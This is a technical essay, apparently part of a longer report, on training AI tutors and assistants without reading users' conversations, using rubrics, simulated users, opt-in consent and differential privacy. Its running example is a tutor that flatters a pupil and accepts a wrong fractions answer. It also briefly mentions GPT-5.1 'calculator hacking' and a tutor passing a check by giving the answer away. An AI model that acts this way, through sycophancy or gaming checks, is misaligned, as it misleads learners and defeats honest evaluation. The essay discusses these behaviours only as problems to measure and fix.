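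For the fractions conversation, a teacher might give a reply four points for telling the pupil that 2/5 is wrong and three for asking her whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than the 1/2 she started with. It is smaller, so it can't be the answer. A reply might also gain one point for a friendly tone and lose eight for accepting 2/5. The honest reply could then score 8 and the compliment −7.

The most developed example is in medicine. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build it. Its 5,000 conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. Responses are marked against 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. In a conversation about starting insulin, for example, *HealthBench* gives five points for explaining why the patient needs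 it.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests replies to clinicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each ending where the model must write the next reply, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each. The scoring adjusts for reply length, which can influence automated marking.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that a company can collect expert feedback on a large scale. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example replies, and researchers turn their comments into rubrics. In a separate comparison covering 3,500 replies, physicians rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those from older models. They also rated them above answers that other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

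That is an impressive result for expert judgement, but OpenAI also drew on its users to get it. It credits better models as well as the physicians, and it says the example replies reflect how patients and clinicians use ChatGPT. It also runs automatic checks on real health conversations, where the share of replies with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months, a figure that rubrics alone couldn't have produced. A small tutoring company couldn't pay for 700,000 reviews, but it probably wouldn't need them for school mathematics, because teachers agree on most of the answers.

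### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Developers need conversations to apply principles and rubrics to. If they can't use their customers' conversations, they can have a language model play the user, an approach researchers tested quite thoroughly in 2026.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice with simulated users makes an assistant better for real ones. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a general model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Separate models, not the simulated users, scored the assistant's replies.

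The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of the time. On WildBench, a test made from other real conversations, their win rates were 55% and 68%. Giving the role-playing simulator a personality, such as an impatient one, raised its assistant's win rate to 61%. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75%.

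These results count against replacing real conversations entirely, and they may overstate how well the role-playing simulator works. Suh and colleagues took its goals from WildChat, whereas a developer with no real conversations would have to invent the goals as well. On the other hand, no company's customers were involved, so a no-training clause would normally let a tutoring company use the better simulator too. The choice of simulator also made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends mostly on getting the right answer, though it mattered most in creative writing. Tutoring falls somewhere between the two, because a sum has one answer but the tutor still has to help a pupil who won't accept it.

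Simulators tend to leave out pupils who won't accept the answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

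The simulators were too polite and too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators gave all the relevant details at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change the subject, whereas people complained. As a result, the assistant completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. A tutor trained with simulated pupils like these would rarely have to maintain its position when a pupil pushed back.

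When GPT-5.1 simulated users, it also gave the assistant much higher marks than people did for seeming human and for whether they would use it again, which is another reason not to let the simulator judge. But the test's automatic check, which covered only whether the booking or order ended up correct, was a poor substitute for people's judgment. People said that 71% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. A tutoring company that checked only for the final answer 5/6 would make a similar mistake, because a tutor can pass by giving the answer away.

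Fine-tuning on real conversations didn't help here. The four simulators trained to behave like people all scored below 68, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions. It suggests that a simulator trained on adults chatting at home may not convincingly imitate a ten-year-old, though none of these studies tested this.

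Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured what simulators leave out. They had a model describe how the user behaved in each of 5,000 real coding conversations, 5,000 real writing conversations, and simulated versions of them, then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. One of their measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (also used as the drift penalty in RLHF), compares the shares of real and simulated users in each group. It grows when simulated users rarely do something that real users often do. If 10% of real pupils argue with the tutor but only 1% of simulated pupils do, and everyone else behaves alike, the divergence is about 0.14.

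Two sets of real users differed by 0.025 on coding and 0.016 on writing. The best of the 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.26 on coding and 0.39 on writing, and the simulator that scored 0.39 had trained on WildChat, the source of the test conversations. Simulators were fairly realistic in what they asked for and the background they gave, but less so in their writing style and in the mix of things they did in each message, such as asking, informing or agreeing. Most also behaved alike, so adding a second simulator doesn't automatically help, but Mehri and colleagues got closer to real users by combining two with different habits.

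### A tutor trained without pupils' conversations

A tutoring company could put these methods together without using any student data:

1. It lists the skills in the curriculum and, from published research on teaching, the common misconceptions about each. Adding the tops and bottoms of fractions is a familiar one.
2. It pays teachers to list the ways pupils resist correction, such as citing their notes, quoting a parent, getting upset or repeating the same answer. With 200 misconceptions, 10 kinds of resistance and 5 styles of writing, it has 10,000 situations.
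3. Teachers play the pupil in a few hundred of these. Several different models play the pupil in the rest, with the teachers' versions as examples of how short and stubborn a pupil's messages can be.
4. Teachers write the principles and, for a smaller set of conversations, detailed rubrics. Ordinary software checks the arithmetic.
5. The company trains the tutor on scores from a judge that uses the principles and rubrics. The simulated pupils never rate a reply.
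6. It tests the tutor on conversations from other teachers, who haven't seen the training material. In some of these the pupil protests and is right, because a tutor that never backs down would be just as bad.

Paying the teachers is affordable. If a teacher takes 20 minutes to play one conversation and earns $50 an hour, 500 conversations cost about $8,300. The company would also need records showing that it followed the school standard's ban on seeded synthetic data.

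This would very probably catch the fractions failure, since a pupil's notes are among the first things a teacher would think of. No study has compared a tutor made this way with one that learned from pupils, so claims that it would be as good overall are guesses.

### What the makers didn't think of

A generator can expose failures its makers did not think of, provided they thought of the situation, so the usual objection that it reproduces only what they thought of is too strong. For example, ordinary requests were enough to trigger GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, so an open-ended audit of replies to invented requests might have found it too. Teachers can also draw on years of experience with real pupils, including some whose excuses no engineer would invent.

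A better objection is that invented conversations don't show how often anything happens. The overall failure rate depends on two quantities for each situation $s$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure} \mid s)$$

The company can measure how often the tutor gives in to pupils in each situation by testing it there many times, but it has to guess how often each situation occurs. Suppose the tutor gives in 20% of the time when a pupil cites her notes and 1% of the time otherwise. If one pupil in 1,000 cites her notes, the tutor gives in about 1.0% of the time overall, and the notes hardly matter. If one in 10 does, the overall rate is 2.9%, and pupils citing their notes account for most of it. The company should fix the fault in either case, but with hundreds of faults to fix, it wouldn't know which to fix first.

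Generators are weakest when people start using a product for something new. OpenAI's experts knew a great deal about ChatGPT in April 2025 and still hadn't made personal advice a priority. Even after that, most tests of how AI handles mental health concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test meant to cover more than emergencies, developed with more than 80 mental health experts. A company can't learn from a mathematics curriculum that pupils have begun telling its AI fractions tutor about trouble at home. Teachers might warn the company, since pupils already confide in them, but they know less about what a child will tell a machine.

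## The case for asking users to opt in

Supporters of opt-in consent would let a developer learn from the conversations of an opt-in cohort, meaning the users or organisations that have agreed to share them, and leave everyone else's alone. A company with a fractions tutor for children, for example, could ask for permission to read what they tell it. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in consent as the standard for messaging services that want to train AI on users' data. It suggests that they request this permission separately from permission to use an AI feature, and ask again from time to time.

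Permission is a good answer to the arguments from consent and purpose, because a person who agrees has consented to the new purpose. It does nothing to prevent memorisation, since a model can memorise a volunteer's words as easily as anyone else's. Permission is also hard to withdraw because, according to the same paper, opting out affects only future training.

### How people can share conversations now

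The simplest way for users to opt in is the feedback button, but a business user who presses it may share more than she expects. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in its commercial products sends the company the entire conversation. Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to five years and train on it, after removing the link to the user's and customer's IDs.

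The other large providers have different terms. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* covers ratings in the Playground, a page where developers try out its models. Under terms updated on 6 October 2026, Google keeps feedback on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, for up to 18 months and uses it for purposes that include fixing bugs and improving safety features. Microsoft stated in 2024 that it didn't train Copilot's foundation models on feedback. In its current guidance for administrators, Microsoft says feedback helps improve "the quality of AI-generated responses", but doesn't explain how.

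| Product | What a rating can send | May the company train on it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial products | The whole conversation | Yes | The organisation's owner or administrator can switch ratings off |
| OpenAI's API Playground | The conversation so far, including uploaded files | Yes | Off unless the organisation's owner switches it on |
| Google's Gemini in Workspace | The rating, plus the prompt, its sources and the reply if the user leaves the boxes ticked | Not the models behind Workspace's AI | The user chooses what to attach |
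| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The rating, and sometimes prompts and replies | Not the foundation models, as of 2024 | The administrator can switch off feedback, or just the attachments, for chosen groups |

Contracts can also leave it unclear whether a company may train on a conversation that a user has rated. Anthropic's school terms forbid training on customer content but let Anthropic use feedback that the customer chooses to give. A thumbs-up is feedback, but the conversation attached to it seems to be content. OpenAI's business terms, as quoted by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, let OpenAI use feedback "without restriction or compensation", which raises the same question.

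Even with clear permission, a rating is a strange way to choose conversations for study. If the pupil in the fractions conversation pressed thumbs-up, the developer would receive the transcript it most needs, but it would be wrongly marked as a success.

Organisations can share much more than ratings. OpenAI's API customers can opt in to sharing all their inputs and outputs, and in return some get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. OpenAI asks these customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. A hospital that followed this request would leave out most of the conversations that make its data worth studying.

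OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells users of business, university, health care and teachers' accounts that their administrator may opt in to sharing their data to improve OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's equivalent is narrower. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, an organisation can share its sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not its ordinary chats. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves the programme. Customers with zero data retention can't join, which excludes some of the organisations that care most about secrecy.

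Developers and researchers can also pay people for their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used finance and health conversations from Measure Protocol, a data company that pays people to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. Others ask people to donate their conversations. In Europe, people can use the GDPR's right of access to get their ChatGPT history and share it, as participants did for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).

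A browser extension can make donating chats almost effortless. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one that collects a user's chats with open models for a public dataset. Users have 24 hours to remove a conversation before the extension posts it, and uninstalling the extension doesn't delete chats they have already donated. Few parents would accept those terms for a ten-year-old, though some might for themselves.

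Finally, a developer can let outsiders study its data under a research agreement. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which two university groups and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose their own questions about roughly 250,000 Claude conversations and saw only aggregated answers. Such an agreement doesn't depend on each user volunteering, because the permission comes mainly from the company.

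### Who can give permission

Consent for a school pupil usually has to come from a parent, and consent for a patient has to come from the patient or, if she can't decide for herself, a legal representative. California's new law doesn't let anyone consent to training on pupils' identifiable data, and a district that adopts the September 2026 school standard gives up the choice to consent.

At work, the organisation normally decides whether to opt in. When an organisation joins the partner programme, Anthropic tells all its members, but one setting covers everyone, so an employee who objects has to persuade their employer or stop using the tool. Asking each employee wouldn't necessarily be better, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board considers that unlikely in most employment relationships, since people may fear the consequences of refusing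 their employer.

None of these people can consent for everyone a conversation mentions. Suppose the pupil tells the tutor that she copied her notes from a friend who missed a month of school for leukaemia treatment. The pupil's mother can agree to share her daughter's words, but not the friend's diagnosis, which is the friend's personal data under the GDPR no matter who typed it.

Contracts mostly pass this problem to the customer. An organisation that shares API data with OpenAI confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions", and OpenAI's service terms make ChatGPT's business customers responsible for getting the necessary consents from their users. The friend isn't a user, and the school may not know that anyone has mentioned her. A careful developer would therefore remove details about other people before storing a shared conversation, but software would miss some of those details,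 as the Presidio results showed.

### Why volunteers can mislead

Suppose that everyone has permission to share and 10% of pupils do. The tutor fails in 0.2% of their conversations and in 1% of everyone else's. If all pupils use it equally often, the true failure rate is:

$$0.1 \times 0.2\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 0.92\%$$

A developer that looked only at the opt-in cohort would report 0.2%, which understates the true rate by a factor of 4.6. Collecting more conversations from the same volunteers would make the 0.2% estimate more precise without correcting this selection bias.

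The size of the error depends on how many people opt in and how different the others are. If $c$ is the share who opt in, $f_{\text{in}}$ their failure rate and $f_{\text{out}}$ everyone else's, then:

$$\text{true rate} - f_{\text{in}} = (1-c)\,(f_{\text{out}} - f_{\text{in}})$$

If 90% of users opted in and the two failure rates stayed the same, the true rate would be 0.28%, only 1.4 times the rate in the cohort.

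The developer can sometimes correct the error by reweighting, which means counting each group of users according to its share of all users instead of its share of volunteers:

$$\hat f = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, \hat f_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of conversations in group $g$, $N$ is the total number, and $\hat f_g$ is the failure rate among the group's volunteers. The hats mark estimates.

The table shows one way the 0.2% might arise. English learners account for half of the conversations, but their families rarely opt in, perhaps because the consent form is in English.

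| Group | Share of all conversations | Share of volunteers' conversations | Failure rate among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English speakers | 50% | 95% | 0.12% |
| English learners | 50% | 5% | 1.72% |

Reweighting gives $0.5 \times 0.12\% + 0.5 \times 1.72\% = 0.92\%$, which is exactly right. It works because, within each group, whether a family consents has nothing to do with whether the tutor fails:

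$$P(\text{failure} \mid g, \text{consents}) = P(\text{failure} \mid g)$$

Each group also needs some volunteers, and the developer must know how large each group is. A school could supply these totals without naming anyone.

The condition can easily fail. Pupils who like arguing with adults might be more likely both to refuse to share their conversations and to keep insisting on 2/5 until the tutor gives in. Schools don't record which pupils like arguing. If, in both groups, the tutor failed with 0.2% of volunteers and 1% of the rest, any reweighting of the volunteers would still give a failure rate of 0.2%.

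The developer can't test the condition on the volunteers alone, because the evidence it needs is in conversations it can't see. Without some assumption about those conversations, it knows only that the true failure rate lies between 0.02%, if the tutor never fails with anyone else, and 90.02%, if the tutor always does.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. In a cohort of 10,000 conversations, only 500 would come from English learners, with about nine failures among them. Nine failures in 500 are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.8% to 3.4%. The overall estimate could then range from about 0.5% to 1.8%, even if the developer knew the other group's rate exactly.

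In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers couldn't read Claude conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their chats. Anthropic found that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for measuring failures than for discovering them. At a rate of 0.2%, the 10,000 volunteered conversations would still contain about 20 failures, which is plenty for an engineer to discover that the tutor gives in. But the volunteered conversations would mislead her about how urgent the problem is and which pupils it affects most.

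### Who agrees to share

The best evidence on consent comes from research using health records. de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse patients' routine records. In one Australian study, Berry and colleagues randomly assigned mothers to an opt-in or opt-out procedure for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Of the mothers who had to opt in, 21% agreed, while 96% stayed in when researchers assumed consent unless the mother objected.

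Mothers with a university education were about 3.4 times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by year 10, and mothers in the highest income group were twice as likely as those in the lowest. In the opt-out group, education and income made no significant difference. This study is probably the most relevant evidence for schools, because parents were deciding about their children's records, though a vaccination record reveals much less than a year of conversations with a tutor.

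Sicker patients may also be missing. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of the patients without consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. Some of those without consent may never have received the form, rather than refused. The bias was limited because about 90% of patients consented. The rate for all patients works out at about 4%, so the consenting group understated it by about a quarter.

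Consent rates ranged from 19% to 99% in the 13 studies that used only an opt-in procedure. The pooled rate was 84%, but about two-thirds of the people came from two large American studies, so it is a poor guide to the rate a tutoring company should expect.

People seem less willing to share their chatbot histories, or at least less likely to finish doing it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) draws on an earlier study that recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025), 237 (21%) of 1,131 surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, shared theirs.

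Part of the gap arises because some people who are willing to donate their data don't manage to do it. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people said they were willing to donate, but only about a third of those succeeded, which is again about 27% of everyone. People who trusted the researchers were more likely to succeed, so a group recruited this way probably includes too few distrustful people.

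A Swiss experiment had a very different result. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had people ask a chatbot about upcoming votes, then asked whether they would donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source model. Of 205 participants, 91.7% agreed. Neither a simple label explaining how the project would use the data nor a panel of detailed privacy settings detectably changed that rate, although people who had the settings used them to restrict what the researchers could do with the data.

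The Swiss participants knew they were in a study and were giving a non-commercial project the one conversation they had just had. The Prolific workers were giving researchers a history they had built up in private. A tutoring company that asks for a year of a child's conversations to improve a product it sells is closer to the second case, and should probably plan for a rate nearer to 27% than 92%.

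Some evidence about the people who donate is reassuring. Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 donors for a second record, their history of work on Prolific, and 425 agreed. Those 425 had used ChatGPT about as much as the donors who refused, with a median of 0.25 conversations a day compared with 0.26, and the two groups had similar demographics. But everyone in this comparison had already donated once, so it can't show how donors differed from the 2,117 eligible people who didn't donate.

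People who donate their chats also share some intimate ones. Only 12% of the Character.AI users surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 93% of those who shared chats included at least one companionship conversation. A developer that relied on surveys would have badly underestimated this use.

Donors can still leave out particular conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 transcripts that companion chatbot users chose to share, and warns that this choice could bias the collection. Reweighting by age or income wouldn't correct this bias, because the missing conversations may belong to the same people as the shared ones. Asking for a complete history avoids the problem but probably makes more people refuse.

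### Getting a more representative cohort

The developer can choose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. If it invites 2,000 randomly chosen families, it knows how many refused and can try to find out why. Suppose 400 agree after one email. The developer then picks 200 of the other 1,600 at random and has someone phone them in their home language, and 140 agree.

The 140 represent the families that a better request can reach, who make up 56% of everyone invited. That leaves 24% unrepresented, instead of 80%. If the tutor fails much more often with the 140 than with the first 400, the developer has learned that its early volunteers gave a misleading picture, and it should worry about the remaining 24% as well.

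How many users agree depends a good deal on how the developer asks. In the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 57% of people consented by post, 86% when someone asked them in person or by telephone, and 90% when the request was part of an intake procedure. Postal studies that sent reminders had a consent rate of 76%, compared with 53% for those that didn't. The studies differed in many other ways, so the method of asking may not explain all of these differences. Parents would probably also agree more often to a request from their child's own teacher than to an email from a company, but some would find the teacher's request harder to refuse.

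Payment can bring in people who don't care about improving AI, but it also changes the mix of people who join. Free tokens, for example, are worth more to a start-up than to a bank. A large payment might pressure the families who most need the money, and they would be selling their child's privacy. The Prolific study also shows that even people used to taking part in paid research often decline.

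Developers that pay people to hold or judge conversations also need to know that a person is doing the work. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to nearly 713,000 pieces of work and found that only 1% of the pieces were done with AI help. About 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these cases, so a developer could prevent most of them by identifying a few people. The developer would have to find those people itself, because the researchers who commissioned the work approved and paid for virtually all of what was done with AI. They approved all 60 pieces that they had ruled on and whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

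Developers can also avoid relying on keen individuals by recruiting whole organisations. A company that joins Anthropic's partner programme shares all its members' Claude Code sessions made through Anthropic's own API. A hospital can agree to de-identification for all its patients at once, which removes selection among patients but means they don't decide for themselves. In an American school, the developer would usually still need parents' consent, though it could ask every family at a parents' evening.

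Whole sites leave selection among the sites themselves. Schools that volunteer may have more confident teachers or better computers, so the developer should approach schools at random within each type and record which ones refuse. It also needs a fair number of them, because pupils at the same school share teachers, textbooks and sometimes the same wrong notes. If a developer collects $n$ conversations, $m$ from each school, they are worth only this many independent ones:

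$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike conversations from the same school are, ranging from 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different schools to 1 if they are identical. If $\rho$ is 0.02, then 5,000 conversations from 10 schools provide as much information as about 455 independent ones, while 5,000 from 100 schools provide as much as about 2,500. But recruiting 100 schools means negotiating with many more districts.

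## The case for learning from conversations without reading them

Volunteers are only some of an assistant's users, and they may not be the ones it serves badly. Some privacy researchers would rather include everyone's conversations and let nobody read them. They see the conflict between learning and privacy as largely a technical problem. A computer can process all the conversations, add a measured amount of noise, and release only results that would have been much the same without any one user's conversations.

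### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy gives "much the same" an exact meaning. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible results:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in O] + \delta$$

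The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a very small allowance, $\delta$. A smaller budget gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Suppose a classmate thinks it equally likely that the pupil in the fractions conversation gave the tutor a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, seeing the result can make him at most 73% sure of either. If $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%. The real leak may be far smaller, but $\varepsilon = 8$ does not guarantee that.

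Privacy budgets add up, so two results at $\varepsilon = 1$ use 2 in total. The developer can publish a private result or train on it without using any more of the budget, as long as the developer doesn't go back to the original data.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is one conversation, $\varepsilon = 1$ protects each conversation well, but a pupil with 50 conversations has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 50, which guarantees her practically nothing.

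### Randomised response

The simplest method suits thumbs ratings. The pupil's device sends her true rating with probability $k$ and the opposite rating otherwise. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, give the standard formula:

$$k = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the device keeps the true rating with probability 0.73. The developer never learns which ratings are true, but it can correct the total. If a share $p$ of pupils like a reply, the expected share of thumbs-up it receives is $q = kp + (1-k)(1-p)$, so it can estimate $p$ from:

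$$p = \frac{q-(1-k)}{2k-1}$$

If 60% of pupils like the reply, about 54.6% of the ratings that arrive will be thumbs-up, and the formula turns 54.6% back into 60%. It also magnifies random error, because it divides by only 0.46. To get the same precision as with true ratings, the developer needs this many times as many:

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2k-1)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

Randomised response needs about 4.7 times as many pupils when opinion is evenly split, about 11 times as many when 90% like the reply, and about 94 times as many when only 1% dislike it. It is therefore worst at measuring rare complaints.

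A developer can also train a reward model on the flipped ratings. If the model predicts that 90% of judges would choose the correction, about 68% of the recorded choices should favour it after flipping. Weng and colleagues proved that it is enough to adjust the predicted probabilities this way and fit the model as usual, although earlier researchers thought a specially designed loss was needed. They also proved that the extra data required is close to the minimum possible.

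A large privacy budget makes randomised response look better than it is. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how people in different regions answered questions about their values. Randomised response gave the most accurate predictions at most budgets. But at $\varepsilon = 9$, with four possible answers, it changes fewer than one answer in 2,000, so the model learns from almost unchanged data.

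Randomised response protects a single rating and does nothing for the conversation around it. It also can't make a misleading rating useful.

### Adding noise to training

To protect the conversation as well, a developer can add noise while it trains the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The developer picks a random batch of $m$ conversations and computes the gradient $g_i$ for each one separately.
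2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, so no conversation can move the weights very far.
3. It adds the shortened gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy average and records how much of the budget it has spent.

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2C^2 I)\right]$$

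Here $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the gradient's length, and the last term is noise of strength $s$, drawn separately for each weight. A model has billions of weights, so the noise can easily drown out what the conversations have in common.

Evidence is mixed on how much this reduces accuracy. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, used DP-SGD to train a 3-billion-parameter model on people's choices between pairs of replies. Even with a weak privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 16$), the trained model agreed with people's choices 55% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary training. Training also took six times as long.

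Gao and Yang (2026) got better results from DP-SGD in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. On the same collection of choices, a similar-sized model's replies beat the reference answers 37.0% of the time at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 38.7% without privacy. On a smaller collection, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 59.1% without privacy to 45.8% at $\varepsilon = 4$.

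Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and Yang searched for a learning rate (the step size $\eta$) that suited noisy training, while Jiang and colleagues report a single, much lower rate for all their experiments. Qi and colleagues also used a higher rate for DP-SGD, because shortening the gradients would otherwise make the updates too small. So the method could still work, but it needs careful tuning and a lot of data. A hospital with a few thousand conversations would lose more accuracy than a company with millions.

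DP-SGD normally protects individual conversations. To protect all of a pupil's conversations together, the developer has to clip their combined gradient, which usually means adding more noise for the same privacy budget.

### Leaving conversations where they are

Federated learning keeps the conversations out of the developer's hands. The developer sends its current model to each school, and the school's own computers train it briefly on their pupils' conversations. Each school sends back only the change in the weights, and the developer averages the changes:

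$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the change from school $j$, $n_j$ is its number of conversations and $n$ is the total. The developer then sends out the new model and repeats the process.

This removes one large store of transcripts that someone could steal or misuse. It doesn't stop the model memorising what pupils wrote, and a school's update can still reveal something about its data. To get a formal privacy guarantee, the schools or the developer still have to limit each contribution and add noise. The guarantee covers individual pupils if they limit each pupil's whole contribution, or schools if they limit each school's.

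The leading assistants are also far too large to run on a school's computers, and few developers would want to give every district a copy of their weights. Developers could avoid these problems by sending less than the full model. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 method that uses a federated system to produce private synthetic data instead.

### Private preference optimisation

Jiang and colleagues designed a cheaper method for cases where only the judge's choice is sensitive. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the ideal trained assistant in reverse, working out the reward from how much the assistant has changed. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$, where:

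$$h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Each training step moves the weights in a direction that depends only on the text. The judge's choice affects only how far they move and which way. If $\psi = \sigma(-h)$ is the size of the step for the recorded choice, the opposite choice would give $\psi - 1$ along the same line. The developer can therefore hide the choice by adding noise to that one number, instead of to billions of weights. The method, PrivDPO, replaces $\psi$ with:

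$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases}\psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\end{cases}$$

At the start of training, $\psi$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, PrivDPO uses 1.08 with probability 0.73 and −1.08 with probability 0.27, so the average is still 0.5. If the judge had chosen the other reply, the same two numbers would appear with their probabilities swapped. Anyone who sees one of the numbers can't be sure which reply the judge chose, but over many examples the errors tend to cancel.

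The table shows how often the trained models agreed with people's choices on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of about 161,000 pairs of replies.

| Model | PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | PrivDPO, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, performance drops by one to three percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the drop is larger, and when another model compared the replies, PrivDPO's beat ordinary DPO's only 40–49% of the time. The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model and added almost no training time. These privacy budgets cover one pass through the data, and each further pass uses the same amount again.

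PrivDPO protects a judge's choice between two replies, and Jiang and colleagues say this isn't enough when the prompts or replies are sensitive. In the fractions case, it would hide which reply the judge preferred, but it would still train on everything the pupil had typed, with no protection. It would suit a teacher who judges invented conversations about religion or sex education and doesn't want her opinions traced to her.

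### Private synthetic preferences

Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, protects the prompt and both replies as well as the choice. It uses the private records to learn what people prefer, then applies those preferences to public prompts:

1. It turns each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It subtracts the rejected reply's numbers from the chosen reply's, which gives a rough description of what the judge liked. Private versions of two standard methods then compress each description to 20 numbers and sort the records into five groups with similar tastes.
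2. For each group, it uses DP-SGD to train a very simple reward model, which multiplies the 20 numbers by 20 weights and adds up the results.
3. An ordinary language model writes five replies to each public prompt. DPPrefSyn picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses that group's reward model to find the best and worst replies. These become a synthetic pair, unless their scores are too close.

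With a total privacy budget of 4, the compression and the grouping each use 0.5 and the reward models use the remaining 3. The proof includes no separate privacy budget for the group sizes, although these come from the private records. A developer should check that the grouping step already adds noise to the group sizes.

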